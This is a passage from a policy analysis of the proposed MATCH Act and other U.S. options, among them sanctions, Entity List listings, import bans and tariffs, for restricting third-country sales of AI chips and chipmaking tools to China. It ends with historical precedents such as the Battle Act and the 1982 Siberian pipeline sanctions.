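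News reports often describe the original bill. On 27 November, five months after Baumgartner had proposed 240 days, EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) still gave the deadline as 150. The current text is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the defence bill that House leaders released on 8 December. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that its version of the MATCH Act is softer than the original. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that this version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that are now allowed to go to China, but does not give its deadline. The softening makes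 150 days unlikely, but it doesn't show that the House kept the 240 days proposed in June.

### Servicing, and the plants that are exempt

The MATCH Act would close the gap that lets Dutch engineers service lawfully delivered machines in Chinese factories. Both versions define servicing to include installation, calibration, repair, training, software updates, troubleshooting and even advice on good maintenance practice. The definition applies whether the engineer is in the factory or on a video call from Veldhoven, where ASML has its headquarters.

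The original bill effectively banned servicing at the listed facilities, because officials would have had to refuse the licences. The June amendment is less consistent. It requires a licence for servicing without saying how officials should decide, but also requires them to certify each year that they judge servicing applications by the standard used for exports, which is a presumption of denial. The difference could matter a good deal to a Chinese factory. Under a plain licence requirement, BIS could let ASML fix a safety fault but refuse to let it improve a machine's accuracy. Under a ban, the factory would have to maintain the machines itself, with whatever parts and skills it could find.

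BIS has no general rule for foreign engineers like the one it applies to Americans, so the bill tries to reach them by controlling the machines they service. Commerce would need to bring the tool in the Chinese factory under the EAR and then require a licence for anyone who services it. The June text suggests that Commerce could do this by "clarifying" General Prohibition 10, but that prohibition applies only when someone knows of a past or impending violation, and ASML delivered many of its machines in China lawfully. A new instruction from Congress would give Commerce a stronger legal basis than a reinterpretation of the old rule, at least in an American court.

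The servicing provision could also penalise countries that comply. Commerce would have to limit its new export controls to the countries that had fallen short, but the licence requirement for servicing has no such limit. If the Netherlands adopted every control and South Korea did not, officials could not make the full certification, and Dutch engineers would need American licences too. Officials could lift the requirement for items exported from the Netherlands, but this would again be at their discretion.

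Both versions exempt chip factories in China that foreign companies already own. The exemption covers only plants that exist when the bill becomes law, and only while a company with its headquarters and ultimate parent outside the countries of concern owns and operates them. This protects the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, which would otherwise be obvious targets because they make advanced chips in China. The exemption leaves existing U.S. rules in place, so it would not restore the standing permission to receive American tools that the two companies have lost.

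The exemption makes the bill easier for South Korea to accept, but it weakens the argument that a tool's location makes it dangerous. The exemption relies on Samsung and SK Hynix to keep the machines, and the knowledge of how to run them, away from Chinese competitors.

### An export control, and only for tools

Under the MATCH Act, a foreign toolmaker would face penalties for breaking a U.S. export rule that covered its product, not simply for having a Chinese customer, so the act would not create freestanding secondary sanctions. The penalties, already in the Export Control Reform Act, include civil fines of up to twice the value of the deal, loss of the right to trade in goods subject to U.S. export controls, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals who wilfully break the rules. The bill does not provide for freezing a company's assets, closing its bank accounts or excluding it from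 government contracts.

The MATCH Act would therefore still cover only items with a link to American technology, although almost any link would be enough. The $50 million tool in the earlier example escaped the de minimis rule with 12% controlled American content. Under the MATCH Act, a single dollar of such content would bring the tool under the bill, as would one chip from a factory that uses American equipment. The bill would not cover a tool without any American input, so it offers little against a future supplier that equips itself entirely with Chinese technology.

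The June amendment adds a step that resembles a sanctions warning. When Commerce extended the controls, BIS would have to write to the chief executive of every company that makes chokepoint tools or components in the allied supplier countries, including countries that had complied, to explain the new obligations and penalties. BIS would also have to write to toolmakers in China. The letters would make it much harder for a company to argue later that its management did not know the rules, which matters because the most serious offences require knowledge.

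The bill aims to hold back the factories that make AI chips, but it does not cover sales of the chips themselves, so it would not affect a Malaysian reseller with a stock of H200s. Separate measures in the December defence bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips and require businesses to track them. McGuire told Reuters that the legislation would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make Commerce require licences for remote access.

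### The case for a deadline and the problems with the draft

Shepardson and Freifeld report Baumgartner's argument that the act would stop China from buying the world's best chipmaking machines. According to the bill's findings, China's own toolmakers cannot yet supply everything an advanced factory needs, so the allies still have equipment worth withholding, but only if they withhold it together. When the United States acts alone, the findings argue, Chinese factories buy from other suppliers, and American companies lose sales without any gain in security. The findings also describe Chinese toolmakers as critical to China's efforts to get around the controls, which is why the bill would cut off components to toolmakers as well as machines to chipmakers.

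Supporters can also point out that the Dutch government decided in 2024 to control two of ASML's immersion models, within a year of BIS claiming authority over them. But the Dutch government already had the legal power to do so. The MATCH Act calls for much more, including measures that some allies lack the legal power to take.

The objection that the bill is too broad is strongest here. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, has made that objection and said that Congress needs to amend the bill before passing it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). IO+ does not report which provisions he meant, but the term "applicable item" is an obvious candidate. It covers anything that is, or could be, subject to the EAR, including any foreign product that contains a chip presumed to come from American equipment. Allies would have to require licences for exports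 of all such items to the listed facilities, and the definition does not limit them to items used in chipmaking. Photocopiers contain chips, for example, so to meet the deadline Germany would need a way to refuse a licence for a German photocopier going to SMIC, or a rule with the same practical effect.

The European Union has no equivalent of the Entity List, so Germany and the Netherlands would probably need new legislation to restrict ordinary goods according to who receives them. A parliament would have to pass it within 240 days, under an explicit threat from a foreign government, though the one extension might add 60 days. A narrower version of the MATCH Act could limit the facility controls to chipmaking tools, parts and materials. This would lose little practical value and remove the part that allies would find hardest to implement.

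The timetable could also undermine the aims of the bill's supporters, because it would give Chinese factories at least eight months' notice of which tools they might lose, and they could use the time to stockpile machines and spare parts. Baumgartner's text requires officials to report on preventing stockpiling, but only if they use the extension. Lengthening the deadline from 150 to 240 days would give allies a more realistic period to negotiate and comply, but it would also give Chinese factories longer to stockpile. Interim limits on sales from the day the law took effect would address this better than a change in the deadline, though they would need allied cooperation from the start.

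Some of the drafting is careless. The clause on reimposing controls refers to the paragraph about certification instead of the paragraph that creates the controls. Lawyers could probably work around this, but a company facing prosecution would have good reason to raise it. The company would have few other ways to contest the controls in court, because the bill adopts the provisions of the Export Control Reform Act that exempt BIS from most ordinary challenges to regulations.

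### Status in December 2026

The MATCH Act is not yet law. Its supporters have attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress considers essential and passes almost every year, because a measure that would struggle to get its own vote can become law that way. By July lawmakers were moving to include it along with two measures on AI chips, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. Beijing called the restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its version of the defence bill later that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

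In early December, Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Under the June text, officials would send their certifications to his committee and to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Shepardson and Freifeld connect the growing support to a controversy about Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom U.S. officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. The controversy concerns access to AI chips, and the MATCH Act has benefited from it largely because it is in the same package as the other chip bills.

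By 8 December, Gallego had warned that the act might slip to 2027, and the Dutch trade minister was preparing to lobby against it in Washington. House leaders released their text that evening with the act still in it, and Shepardson and Freifeld reported that the House could vote within the week. A delay now seems somewhat less likely than Gallego's remarks suggested, but it remains possible because the Senate also has to agree to the bill, and negotiators can still remove or rewrite sections of the text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages.

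If the act were delayed into 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again, because bills lapse when a Congress ends in early January. Gallego expects there to be enough political support to keep restricting China's access to chip technology. BIS could also act without Congress, for instance by ending the Dutch and Japanese exemptions from the equipment rule, but it would have much more difficulty imposing the servicing requirement on its own.

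## Penalties that need no American content in the goods

The MATCH Act and the export rules it builds on apply only to goods with some link to American technology. The U.S. government can also penalize the seller itself, whatever its goods contain, because most large companies clear payments in dollars, buy American parts, sell to American customers, or send executives to the United States.

| Measure | Main legal basis | Who decides | What happens to the seller |
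|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking sanctions | IEEPA | President, then OFAC | Loses access to its U.S. property and to all dealings with Americans |
| Limits on its banks | IEEPA or a specific statute | Treasury | Its banks lose their accounts at American banks, or drop the seller to keep them |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act | A committee led by Commerce | Cannot receive items under U.S. control without a licence |
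| Import ban | IEEPA or trade laws | Usually the president | Cannot sell the banned goods in the United States |
| Contract exclusion | Annual defence acts | Congress and federal agencies | Loses federal sales, and possibly sales to federal contractors |
| Tariffs on its country | Trade laws | President or trade representative | Pays nothing itself, unless its own goods are among those taxed |
| Visa bans | Immigration and Nationality Act | President or State Department | Its executives cannot enter the United States |

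### Freezing the seller's money

The president's power to freeze a foreign company's property comes from IEEPA. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president may then block or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The act does not limit this power based on where goods came from or how they were made.

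In practice, the president signs an executive order describing whom the Treasury may sanction, and OFAC then adds individual companies to its blocking list. No order yet covers chip sales to China specifically. President Biden declared an emergency in 2023 over China's progress in chips, AI and quantum computing, but used it only to restrict American investment. A new order could rely on the same emergency declaration. It would be awkward to call Malaysian sales of H200s an extraordinary threat while Washington licenses the same trade, although courts rarely question a president's emergency findings.

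Once OFAC lists a company, American banks must freeze any of its money that reaches them, including dollars passing through New York on their way to or from another foreign company. The freeze also covers any company it owns at least half of. Foreign banks usually close the listed company's accounts to protect their own access to dollars. The company still legally owns its frozen property, and OFAC can license some of its business to continue.

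Blocking ASML would stop Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona factory from buying its machines or paying for repairs, and no other company makes EUV machines. OFAC could license that trade, but ASML would then keep much of the business that the sanction was meant to threaten.

OFAC could also start with the Chinese buyer, such as SMIC or Huawei, neither of which is under blocking sanctions. If OFAC blocked SMIC, it could probably also block anyone who supplied SMIC with goods or services, because most blocking orders allow this. Some members of Congress have suggested blocking companies that are already on the Entity List. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Are ‘Messier Option’ to Address Legacy Chip Concerns, Researchers Say* (2024) quotes Rhodium Group, which called this the "bluntest approach" and expected it to disrupt electronics supply chains and meet heavy resistance from U.S.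 partners. SMIC makes a lot of ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so blocking it to stop ASML's service visits would also catch companies that buy those chips.

The Treasury can put pressure on the seller's banks too. Under a model that Congress used against Iran in 2010, it can close or restrict a foreign bank's accounts at American banks if the foreign bank knowingly handles significant transactions for certain sanctioned parties. The Hong Kong Autonomy Act of 2020 exposes banks to similar penalties for doing significant business with people whom Washington has sanctioned for undermining Hong Kong's autonomy. Both laws depend on lists of names, which banks are good at screening for, but banks are much worse at screening for products. If a trading company in Shenzhen pays one in Johor for "servers", the bank cannot easily tell what is inside them. Limits on banks would therefore work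 best once OFAC had listed the seller or the buyer.

### Cutting off supplies, sales and travel

The Entity List restricts what the seller can buy. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a company by majority vote but can remove it only by unanimous vote. BIS can limit the licence requirement to particular items, so listing is easier to adjust than blocking. For example, if BIS listed ASML for light sources, ASML's plant in San Diego would need a licence to send them to its parent company in the Netherlands. Listing doesn't affect the seller's bank accounts or its sales to Americans, and it can't hurt a company that buys nothing subject to U.S. export controls.

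An import ban limits what the seller can sell in the United States. Congress imposed one on Toshiba's machine-tool subsidiary in 1988, and the president could impose one under IEEPA. Section 233 of the Trade Expansion Act also lets the president restrict imports from anyone who violates a national-security export control. That could apply to a smuggler but not to a company making a lawful sale.

Other import laws fit this purpose poorly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War*, a 2024 memo on keeping Chinese chips out of the American market, describes two. Section 337 of the Tariff Act lets the International Trade Commission exclude goods linked to intellectual-property theft and other unfair practices, but the commission is independent of the White House and its procedure is slow. The Commerce Department can also restrict imports of digital technology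 that threatens security, but only if the technology has ties to foreign adversaries. That power might apply to a foundry under Chinese control but would not apply to a Dutch toolmaker.

Any ban on a foundry's chips would also have to cover the products that contain them. According to the memo, a 25% tariff in 2018 cut direct U.S. imports of Chinese chips by about 72%, but did nothing about Chinese chips inside phones, cars and other goods, which probably make up most of the total. Customs officers can't tell who made the chips in a finished phone by looking at it, so importers would have to trace and report their suppliers.

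Congress has already passed two kinds of contract exclusion aimed at Chinese technology companies. Section 5949 of the defence act for 2023 prohibits federal agencies from buying chips made by SMIC, YMTC and CXMT for critical uses, starting in December 2027. The Federation of American Scientists points out that state governments, and companies without federal contracts, could still buy these chips. Section 889 of the 2019 act goes further and bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies, even in work unrelated to the contract.

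A ban on federal purchases of ASML's machines would hardly affect the company, because federal agencies buy few lithography machines. A ban on federal contractors' use of the machines would affect it a great deal, but would force Intel and other American chipmakers to choose between their federal contracts and the machines they need to make chips.

Visa bans target individuals. The Immigration and Nationality Act lets the president suspend the entry of any foreigners whose presence the president considers harmful to U.S. interests, and the State Department has restricted visas for some Huawei employees. A ban does little harm to the United States and doesn't interrupt supply chains. But a banned executive can still run the company by video call, and the owner of a small trading company may never have planned to visit the United States.

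### Tariffs after the Supreme Court's ruling

Until February 2026, a president who wanted to punish a seller's home country could put a tariff on all its goods under IEEPA, at any rate and without an investigation. President Trump had used the act to impose tariffs on most of the world. On 20 February, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation, but the majority held that this power does not include the power to tax, and that when Congress lets a president set tariffs, it does so explicitly and with limits.

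The ruling leaves blocking sanctions and import bans in place. The Court gave both as examples of what IEEPA allows, citing an earlier ban on diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Trump was probably right to say afterwards that he could still impose a complete embargo on a country. A president could therefore ban every Malaysian product under the act but could not charge a 1% duty on any of them. The government had argued that this makes no sense because a tariff is milder than a ban. The Court replied that the power to impose tariffs is different in kind because it raises revenue. It declined to define the limits of the power to regulate imports, so it is unclear how far a president could go with quotas or partial bans.

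Other laws still allow tariffs, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) lists five. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the quickest to use, and Trump turned to it within days of the ruling. But it is meant for international payments problems, and Mondaq's *Trump Imposes Section 122 Tariffs After Halting IEEPA Tariffs* gives its limits as 15% and 150 days. Section 201 of the same act protects American industries from surges of imports, and Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930 is for countries that discriminate against American commerce. None of these has an obvious connection to selling chips or tools to China.

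Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act looks more promising because it concerns national security, and it is the legal basis for the 25% duty on H200s bound for China. But it requires the Commerce Department to find that imports of a product threaten national security. The department could perhaps find this for lithography machines, but the danger here comes from Dutch exports to China, and American chipmakers would pay the duty.

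Section 301 of the Trade Act fits best. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes it as the main tool against particular countries' policies. It permits tariffs and other sanctions against countries whose trade practices are "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Wiseman, 2026, *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*). The U.S. trade representative could argue that the Dutch government acts unreasonably when it lets ASML take sales that American toolmakers must give up. This would be a new use of the law, and a court might not accept that a country's refusal to restrict its own exports is an unfair trade practice.

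Section 301 gives the tariff power to the trade representative rather than the president, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Section 301 Tariffs to Address Forced Labor* explains, and requires an investigation first. The investigation need not take long. On 2 June, less than four months after the ruling, the trade representative proposed tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on sixty trading partners over forced labour. But a tariff on Malaysia would fall mainly on manufacturers with no connection to AI chips and on their American customers, and a trader who smuggles chips to Shenzhen would not pay it.

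### Proposals in Congress

Few bills would sanction foreign companies for supplying China with technology, and none appears to be designed for third-country sellers of chips or chipmaking equipment. The closest is the *China Technology Transfer Control Act of 2025* (H.R. 1122), which U.S. Representative Mark Green, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced in February 2025. It would require the president to impose blocking sanctions on any foreign person that knowingly sells China "covered national interest technology", including technology that would add significantly to China's military potential. The president would not have to declare an emergency. But the bill covers only technology "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", so it would add a harsher penalty for sales that U.S. export law already covers. The American Institute of Physics' page tracking the bill shows no cosponsors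 and no action since its introduction. Green has since left Congress.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *NO LIMITS Act of 2025* (2025) is mainly about Chinese support for Russia's war in Ukraine. John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 2914 in April 2025. One clause might go further than Green's bill. It would allow the president to block any foreign person that helps to evade U.S. export controls for the benefit of China's armed forces or intelligence services, directly or indirectly. It also covers anyone who produces "dual-use technology" for their benefit, and this part mentions neither American content nor a breach of U.S. law. It could therefore apply to a foreign foundry that uses only Chinese machines, if the president determined that China's military benefited from the chips. Sales to Tencent, one of the licensed buyers of H200s, might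 be enough, because the Defense Department calls it a Chinese military company, according to Khawam (2026) in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*.

In May 2025 the House debated H.R. 1486, a bill from Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican. The *Economic Espionage Prevention Act* (2025), as printed in the Congressional Record, would allow asset freezes and visa bans for violating U.S. export-control laws, but only against a "foreign adversary entity". It defines "foreign adversary" by reference to a list of countries that includes China, but doesn't define "foreign adversary entity". A Malaysian company that a Chinese parent secretly controls might count, but ASML would not.

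Other bills have different targets. The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart China Act of 2025* (2025) would sanction certain Chinese persons, and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would allow sanctions on Chinese AI companies accused of misusing American models, according to The Next Web. Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced four bills in August 2026. According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), these would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring export-control cases, let BIS hire up to 25 outside specialists at a time, and order two reviews. They would not create new sanctions on sellers. The AI Overwatch Act works through American export licences, which Congress would get 30 days to review.

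Think tanks do not seem to have produced a detailed proposal either. Rhodium Group discussed blocking Chinese chipmakers, not their suppliers. Anyone drafting a chip-specific law would have to borrow from these bills and from older statutes on Iran, Russia and Hong Kong.

### Writing a chip-specific sanctions law

If Congress deleted the words about U.S. jurisdiction, Green's bill would become a true secondary sanction, but it would be far too broad. The bill covers technology used to produce anything on a list that includes cars, farm machinery and railway equipment, and it penalises buying from China as well as selling to it. A German carmaker that bought Chinese robotics software for its production line could then have its American assets frozen.

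A chip law needs a much shorter list. Congress could use the performance thresholds that BIS already applies to AI chips and the control-list entries for chipmaking equipment, and drop the requirement that the item be subject to the EAR. It could copy the MATCH Act's definition for services. Chips that Washington licenses for sale to China are harder to handle. Congress could cover only chips above the limits of the January 2026 policy. Or it could exempt foreign sales that meet the same conditions, including testing and a cap on volume, but someone would have to check that they do.

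**Minimum sale size.** The Iran Sanctions Act, a 1996 law that Congress has expanded several times, applies to some sales of refinery equipment worth at least $1 million each, or $5 million in total over twelve months. If an H200 costs $30,000, $1 million buys 33, and BIS's threshold for remote access to data centres, about 760 H200s, would be worth almost $23 million. A limit on total processing performance would be better than one in dollars, because chip prices change and sellers can understate them on invoices. Neither limit suits servicing, because a cheap visit can keep a $50 million machine running. The law could cover all servicing of listed machines except urgent safety repairs.

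Many statutes apply to "significant" transactions instead of setting a numerical threshold. To decide whether a transaction is significant, OFAC considers its size, how often the company has made similar ones, whether managers knew about it, and whether anyone tried to hide it. This makes it harder for a trader to avoid sanctions by splitting a large order into small ones, but honest companies can't be sure which transactions will count as significant.

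**Knowledge.** All three House bills define "knowingly" to include cases where the seller should have known. This standard is sensible for ASML, whose engineers work inside the customer's factory. A reseller may honestly not know where its customer will send a server, so the law could protect resellers that checked the end user and kept records. IEEPA orders often have no knowledge test for companies that give a sanctioned party material support, which makes the government's job easier but is harsh on distant suppliers.

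Green's bill says the president "shall" block sellers, while the other two bills say "may". A president who doesn't want to act can still avoid a mandatory law by not making the necessary finding. But a mandatory law is harder to trade away quietly in talks with Beijing, because the president has to issue a waiver and explain it to Congress. Congress could strengthen the law by requiring the president to announce a decision within, say, 90 days of receiving credible evidence about a company.

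All three bills rely on blocking, and only McCormick's adds another penalty, a visa ban. That leaves little between doing nothing and cutting a company off completely. The Iran Sanctions Act lists twelve penalties and requires the president to impose at least five. The twelve include denying export licences and federal contracts, limiting loans from American banks, barring executives from the United States, and blocking property. The Hong Kong Autonomy Act requires the president to impose at least five of its ten penalties on a bank within a year of the bank being named, and all ten within two years. This kind of schedule would make more sense for a toolmaker than immediate blocking, because the company could end its service contracts before the harshest penalties took effect.

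All three House bills expressly exclude sanctions on imported goods, which rules out import bans. Sanctions bills often do this because import measures would involve the House's tax committee, which also handles trade. The exclusion would remove one of the more useful penalties against a foundry that wants to sell chips in America.

**Parents and subsidiaries.** OFAC's ownership rule extends sanctions from a blocked party to any company it owns at least half of. The Iran Sanctions Act can also penalise a parent that knew or should have known what its subsidiary was doing. This prevents a large company from putting its Chinese business in a small subsidiary and sacrificing it. The Iran Sanctions Act also covers successor companies, which matters more for traders. The NO LIMITS Act shows the risks of naming companies in a statute. It lists more than forty Chinese companies and then adds "any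 subsidiary, affiliate, or successor" without defining an affiliate. It lists one company twice, and also lists Dahua, a surveillance camera maker, twice under slightly different names.

**Waivers.** Green's bill would let the president waive sanctions indefinitely in the "national security interests" of the United States. McCormick's uses the same test but limits each waiver to 180 days. The NO LIMITS Act allows only 90 days and requires the waiver to be "vital to the national interests", which is harder to claim for a routine trade deal. The 180-day and 90-day waivers are renewable. Congress could reserve the right to reject a waiver by joint resolution, but it would seldom succeed in blocking one. Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under a similar procedure and none has stopped a sale, because a president can veto the resolution.

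The simplest exemption for countries that join the controls would cover any sale their governments had licensed under rules equivalent to the American ones. A narrower version, modeled on the Iran Sanctions Act, would let the president grant a twelve-month waiver to companies whose government was cooperating closely. The broader exemption would give allied companies more certainty, but it depends on the ally's licensing officials, so Congress would need a way to withdraw it if they approved too many sales. Under either version, Congress could copy the test in the December 2024 equipment rule, which is based on both the exporter's nationality and where it ships from.

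None of the three bills sets out how a sanctioned company gets off the list, so removal would depend on OFAC's ordinary procedure. Under the Iran Sanctions Act, penalties last at least two years, or at least one if the president certifies that the company has stopped the sanctioned activity and given reliable assurances that it won't resume. A minimum term deters companies from planning to sell until they are caught and then stop. But a sanctioned toolmaker that cancels its Chinese contracts would still get no relief for the first year. The Iran law partly solves this by letting the president drop a case before imposing penalties if the company has already stopped.

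### The three sellers

| Measure | Malaysian reseller | Dutch servicer | Future foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Hurts if it uses dollars, but its owners can start again | Severe, and stops American factories from repairing their machines | Severe only if it has business outside China |
| Limits on banks | Useful once OFAC has named it | Its banks would probably react quickly | Weak if customers pay in yuan through Chinese banks |
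| Entity List | Ends lawful purchases of American chips | Threatens American parts | Little or no effect on production |
| Import ban | No effect, as it sells nothing there | Deprives American factories of its machines | Useful if it covers products containing the chips |
| Contract exclusion | No effect | Small, unless it covers contractors' use | Keeps its chips out of federal purchases |
| Tariffs | Mostly hit other Malaysian exporters | Mostly hit other Dutch exporters | Mostly hit other exporters in its country |
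| Visa bans | Follow the owners to their next company | Inconvenient for managers with American offices | Inconvenient for some executives |

The Malaysian reseller has already broken U.S. export law, so the U.S. government doesn't need a new statute to act against it. A fine or an Entity Listing may achieve little if the owners can register another company the following week. Sanctions would add to these penalties mainly if they named the owners and directors personally and covered successor companies.

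Blocking sanctions and import bans against the Dutch service company would do too much damage in the United States. A sanctions law could begin with a private warning and a period to wind down the contracts, then impose visa bans and limits on loans, and only later restrict the supply of American parts. It might also penalise the service business separately from the sale of new machines, though ASML could get around this by moving staff and contracts between its subsidiaries. If the Netherlands adopted equivalent controls on servicing, the exemption for participating countries would end the threat of sanctions.

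Congress could address the future foundry with a clause that would take effect only after Commerce certified that a company outside China was producing AI chips above the control threshold without any American technology. The clause would give companies notice before they invested in such a plant, and would not threaten ASML or Samsung, which are not its targets. It would also need to cover the foundry's equipment suppliers, since a Chinese toolmaker with no business in America might be willing to equip a second plant under another owner.

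## What earlier sanctions on third-country sellers achieved

Washington has threatened foreign exporters over their trade with adversaries since the early Cold War. In the four cases below, it put pressure first on governments, then on companies that used American technology, then on companies that had broken their own country's law, and most recently on banks.

| Case | What triggered the penalty | Penalty | What happened |
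|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Act, 1951 | A government let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc | Loss of U.S. aid | President Truman kept the aid going in all the early cases |
| Pipeline sanctions, 1982 | European companies supplied equipment based on U.S. technology | Loss of American oil and gas goods and technology | Four governments backed the companies, and President Reagan gave way within five months |
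| Toshiba–Kongsberg, 1988 | Two companies broke their own countries' export rules | Import and procurement bans | Japan and Norway tightened their controls before the bans began |
| Executive Order 14114, 2023 | Foreign banks handled payments for Russia's military suppliers | Loss of access to dollars | Payments slowed, then partly recovered by new routes |

### CoCom and the Battle Act

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. By 1983 its fifteen members were Japan and all of NATO except Iceland and Spain, according to *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. CoCom was informal and worked by consensus, and each member enforced the agreed lists through its own export law.

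Congress added an American penalty in October 1951 with the *Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act* (1951), usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor. The penalty applied to governments rather than companies. If a country that received American aid knowingly permitted shipments of arms or atomic materials to the Soviet bloc, the United States had to end all military, economic and financial aid to that country. The same penalty applied to shipments of oil, strategic transport equipment and important goods for making weapons, but the president could continue aid in these cases if ending it would clearly harm American security. For countries that received no aid, the act set no penalty and only required the president to invite them to cooperate.

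The breaches began almost at once. The Netherlands allowed a shipment of oil-drilling equipment to Poland, Italy a grinding machine to Romania, and Denmark a tanker to the Soviet Union. Truman continued aid to all three. In December 1952 he also continued aid to Britain, France and Italy, which had allowed shipments of ball bearings, rolling-mill equipment and other goods worth $2.5 million. In his letter to Congress, which the Truman Library has published, he weighed that sum against an American investment of $25 billion in Western Europe since the war. He also argued that cutting off aid would increase the flow of strategic goods to the East, because aid had helped Europeans depend less on Soviet-bloc coal, grain and timber.

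The law may still have had some effect. Washington asked the Europeans to freeze deliveries under contracts they had signed before the embargo lists took effect, and after a joint review they cancelled about a quarter of them. They defended the rest by saying that they had signed in good faith and that in many cases the Soviet bloc had already delivered its side of the exchange. But European controls in general were due only in small part to the act, since Britain, as Truman pointed out, had introduced its own before the United States did.

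The law gave Truman no option between ending all aid to a major ally and doing nothing. A chip law that provided only for blocking sanctions would put a president in much the same position with ASML. The aid also gave Washington a kind of leverage that it no longer has over rich allies. Congress replaced the act in 1979 (U.S. Code 2010).

CoCom itself achieved more through persuasion. The Office of Technology Assessment found that CoCom worked well when its members agreed that a control was necessary, and that the allies listened when American officials brought detailed evidence that the Soviet military was using a particular Western technology. They were much less willing to accept the broad American view of what counted as military.

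Supplier countries disagreed over an embargo on steel pipe for the Soviet Union. In October 1962 three West German companies contracted to sell it $28 million of large-diameter pipe for an oil pipeline. The United States could not get a formal Western embargo, but it did obtain an informal NATO resolution against the sales. West Germany barred the companies from delivering, which nearly brought down its government. Britain treated the resolution as non-binding, Italy fulfilled its existing contracts, and Japan and Sweden kept selling. The Soviet Union made none of the largest pipe in 1961 but was making 600,000 tons a year by 1965, though of somewhat lower quality, and it finished the pipeline slightly late.

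These details come from a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), an information pack for Congress. By the time of the article, Washington was asking the Germans to give up business on another pipeline. The historian Angela Stent told the newspaper that they would not do so again while their competitors and allies went ahead.

### The Siberian gas pipeline, 1982

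The new pipeline would carry natural gas more than 3,000 miles from Siberia to Western Europe. Its compressor stations needed large turbines, which European companies were building to General Electric's designs under licence. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying its licensees with $175 million of rotors, the turbines' central spinning parts. The licensees turned to Alsthom-Atlantique, a French company that could make the same rotors under its own General Electric licence.

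In June 1982 Reagan closed that route by extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. Since the early 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service, American companies' license agreements had required foreign licensees to follow U.S. export regulations when they resold the technology or products made with it. The administration cited that clause as its legal basis for stopping deliveries under contracts that the Europeans had already signed with Moscow. One was worth $265 million to AEG-Kanis, whose German parent company was close to bankruptcy.

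Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their companies, and the British and French governments ordered theirs to deliver. In August the French freighter Borodine left Le Havre for Riga with three compressors on board. The United States responded by banning exports of American goods and technology to two companies, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S.* (Papers Past). It later penalised four more: AEG-Kanis and Mannesmann in Germany, John Brown in Britain and Nuovo Pignone in Italy. By then it had narrowed the ban to goods and technology for the oil and gas industry, but the sanctions still hurt. Margaret Thatcher said in a written answer that John Brown had been incurring "heavy penalties" for trying to fulfil its contracts (Hansard, *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*).

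Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November, less than five months after he had extended them. *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), the National Security Council's minutes of a White House meeting four days earlier, shows why. George Shultz, the secretary of state, expected the Soviets to finish the pipeline eventually, and did not want the sanctions to look like a failure by still being in force when that happened. Malcolm Baldrige, the commerce secretary, thought the sanctions were then at their most effective and would weaken within a couple of years as companies found ways around them. He also objected that a compromise under discussion would restrict American companies while the Europeans took their business.

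Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, wanted to maintain some of the pressure. He said that in four months Alsthom had shown no sign that it could replace General Electric, and that most observers thought it would need at least two years. If he was right, the United States had technical leverage over the project and gave it up before anyone could see how much delay that leverage would cause.

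The allies made some concessions in return. In his radio address, published by the Reagan Library, Reagan announced that they would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied the alternatives, and would strengthen CoCom's controls and coordinate their export credits. Weinberger had called the paper behind these commitments "basically an agreement to consider an agreement". The Office of Technology Assessment was also largely unimpressed. Demand for Soviet gas had already fallen, so the Europeans gave up little by promising not to sign new contracts, and the French government denied making any such deal.

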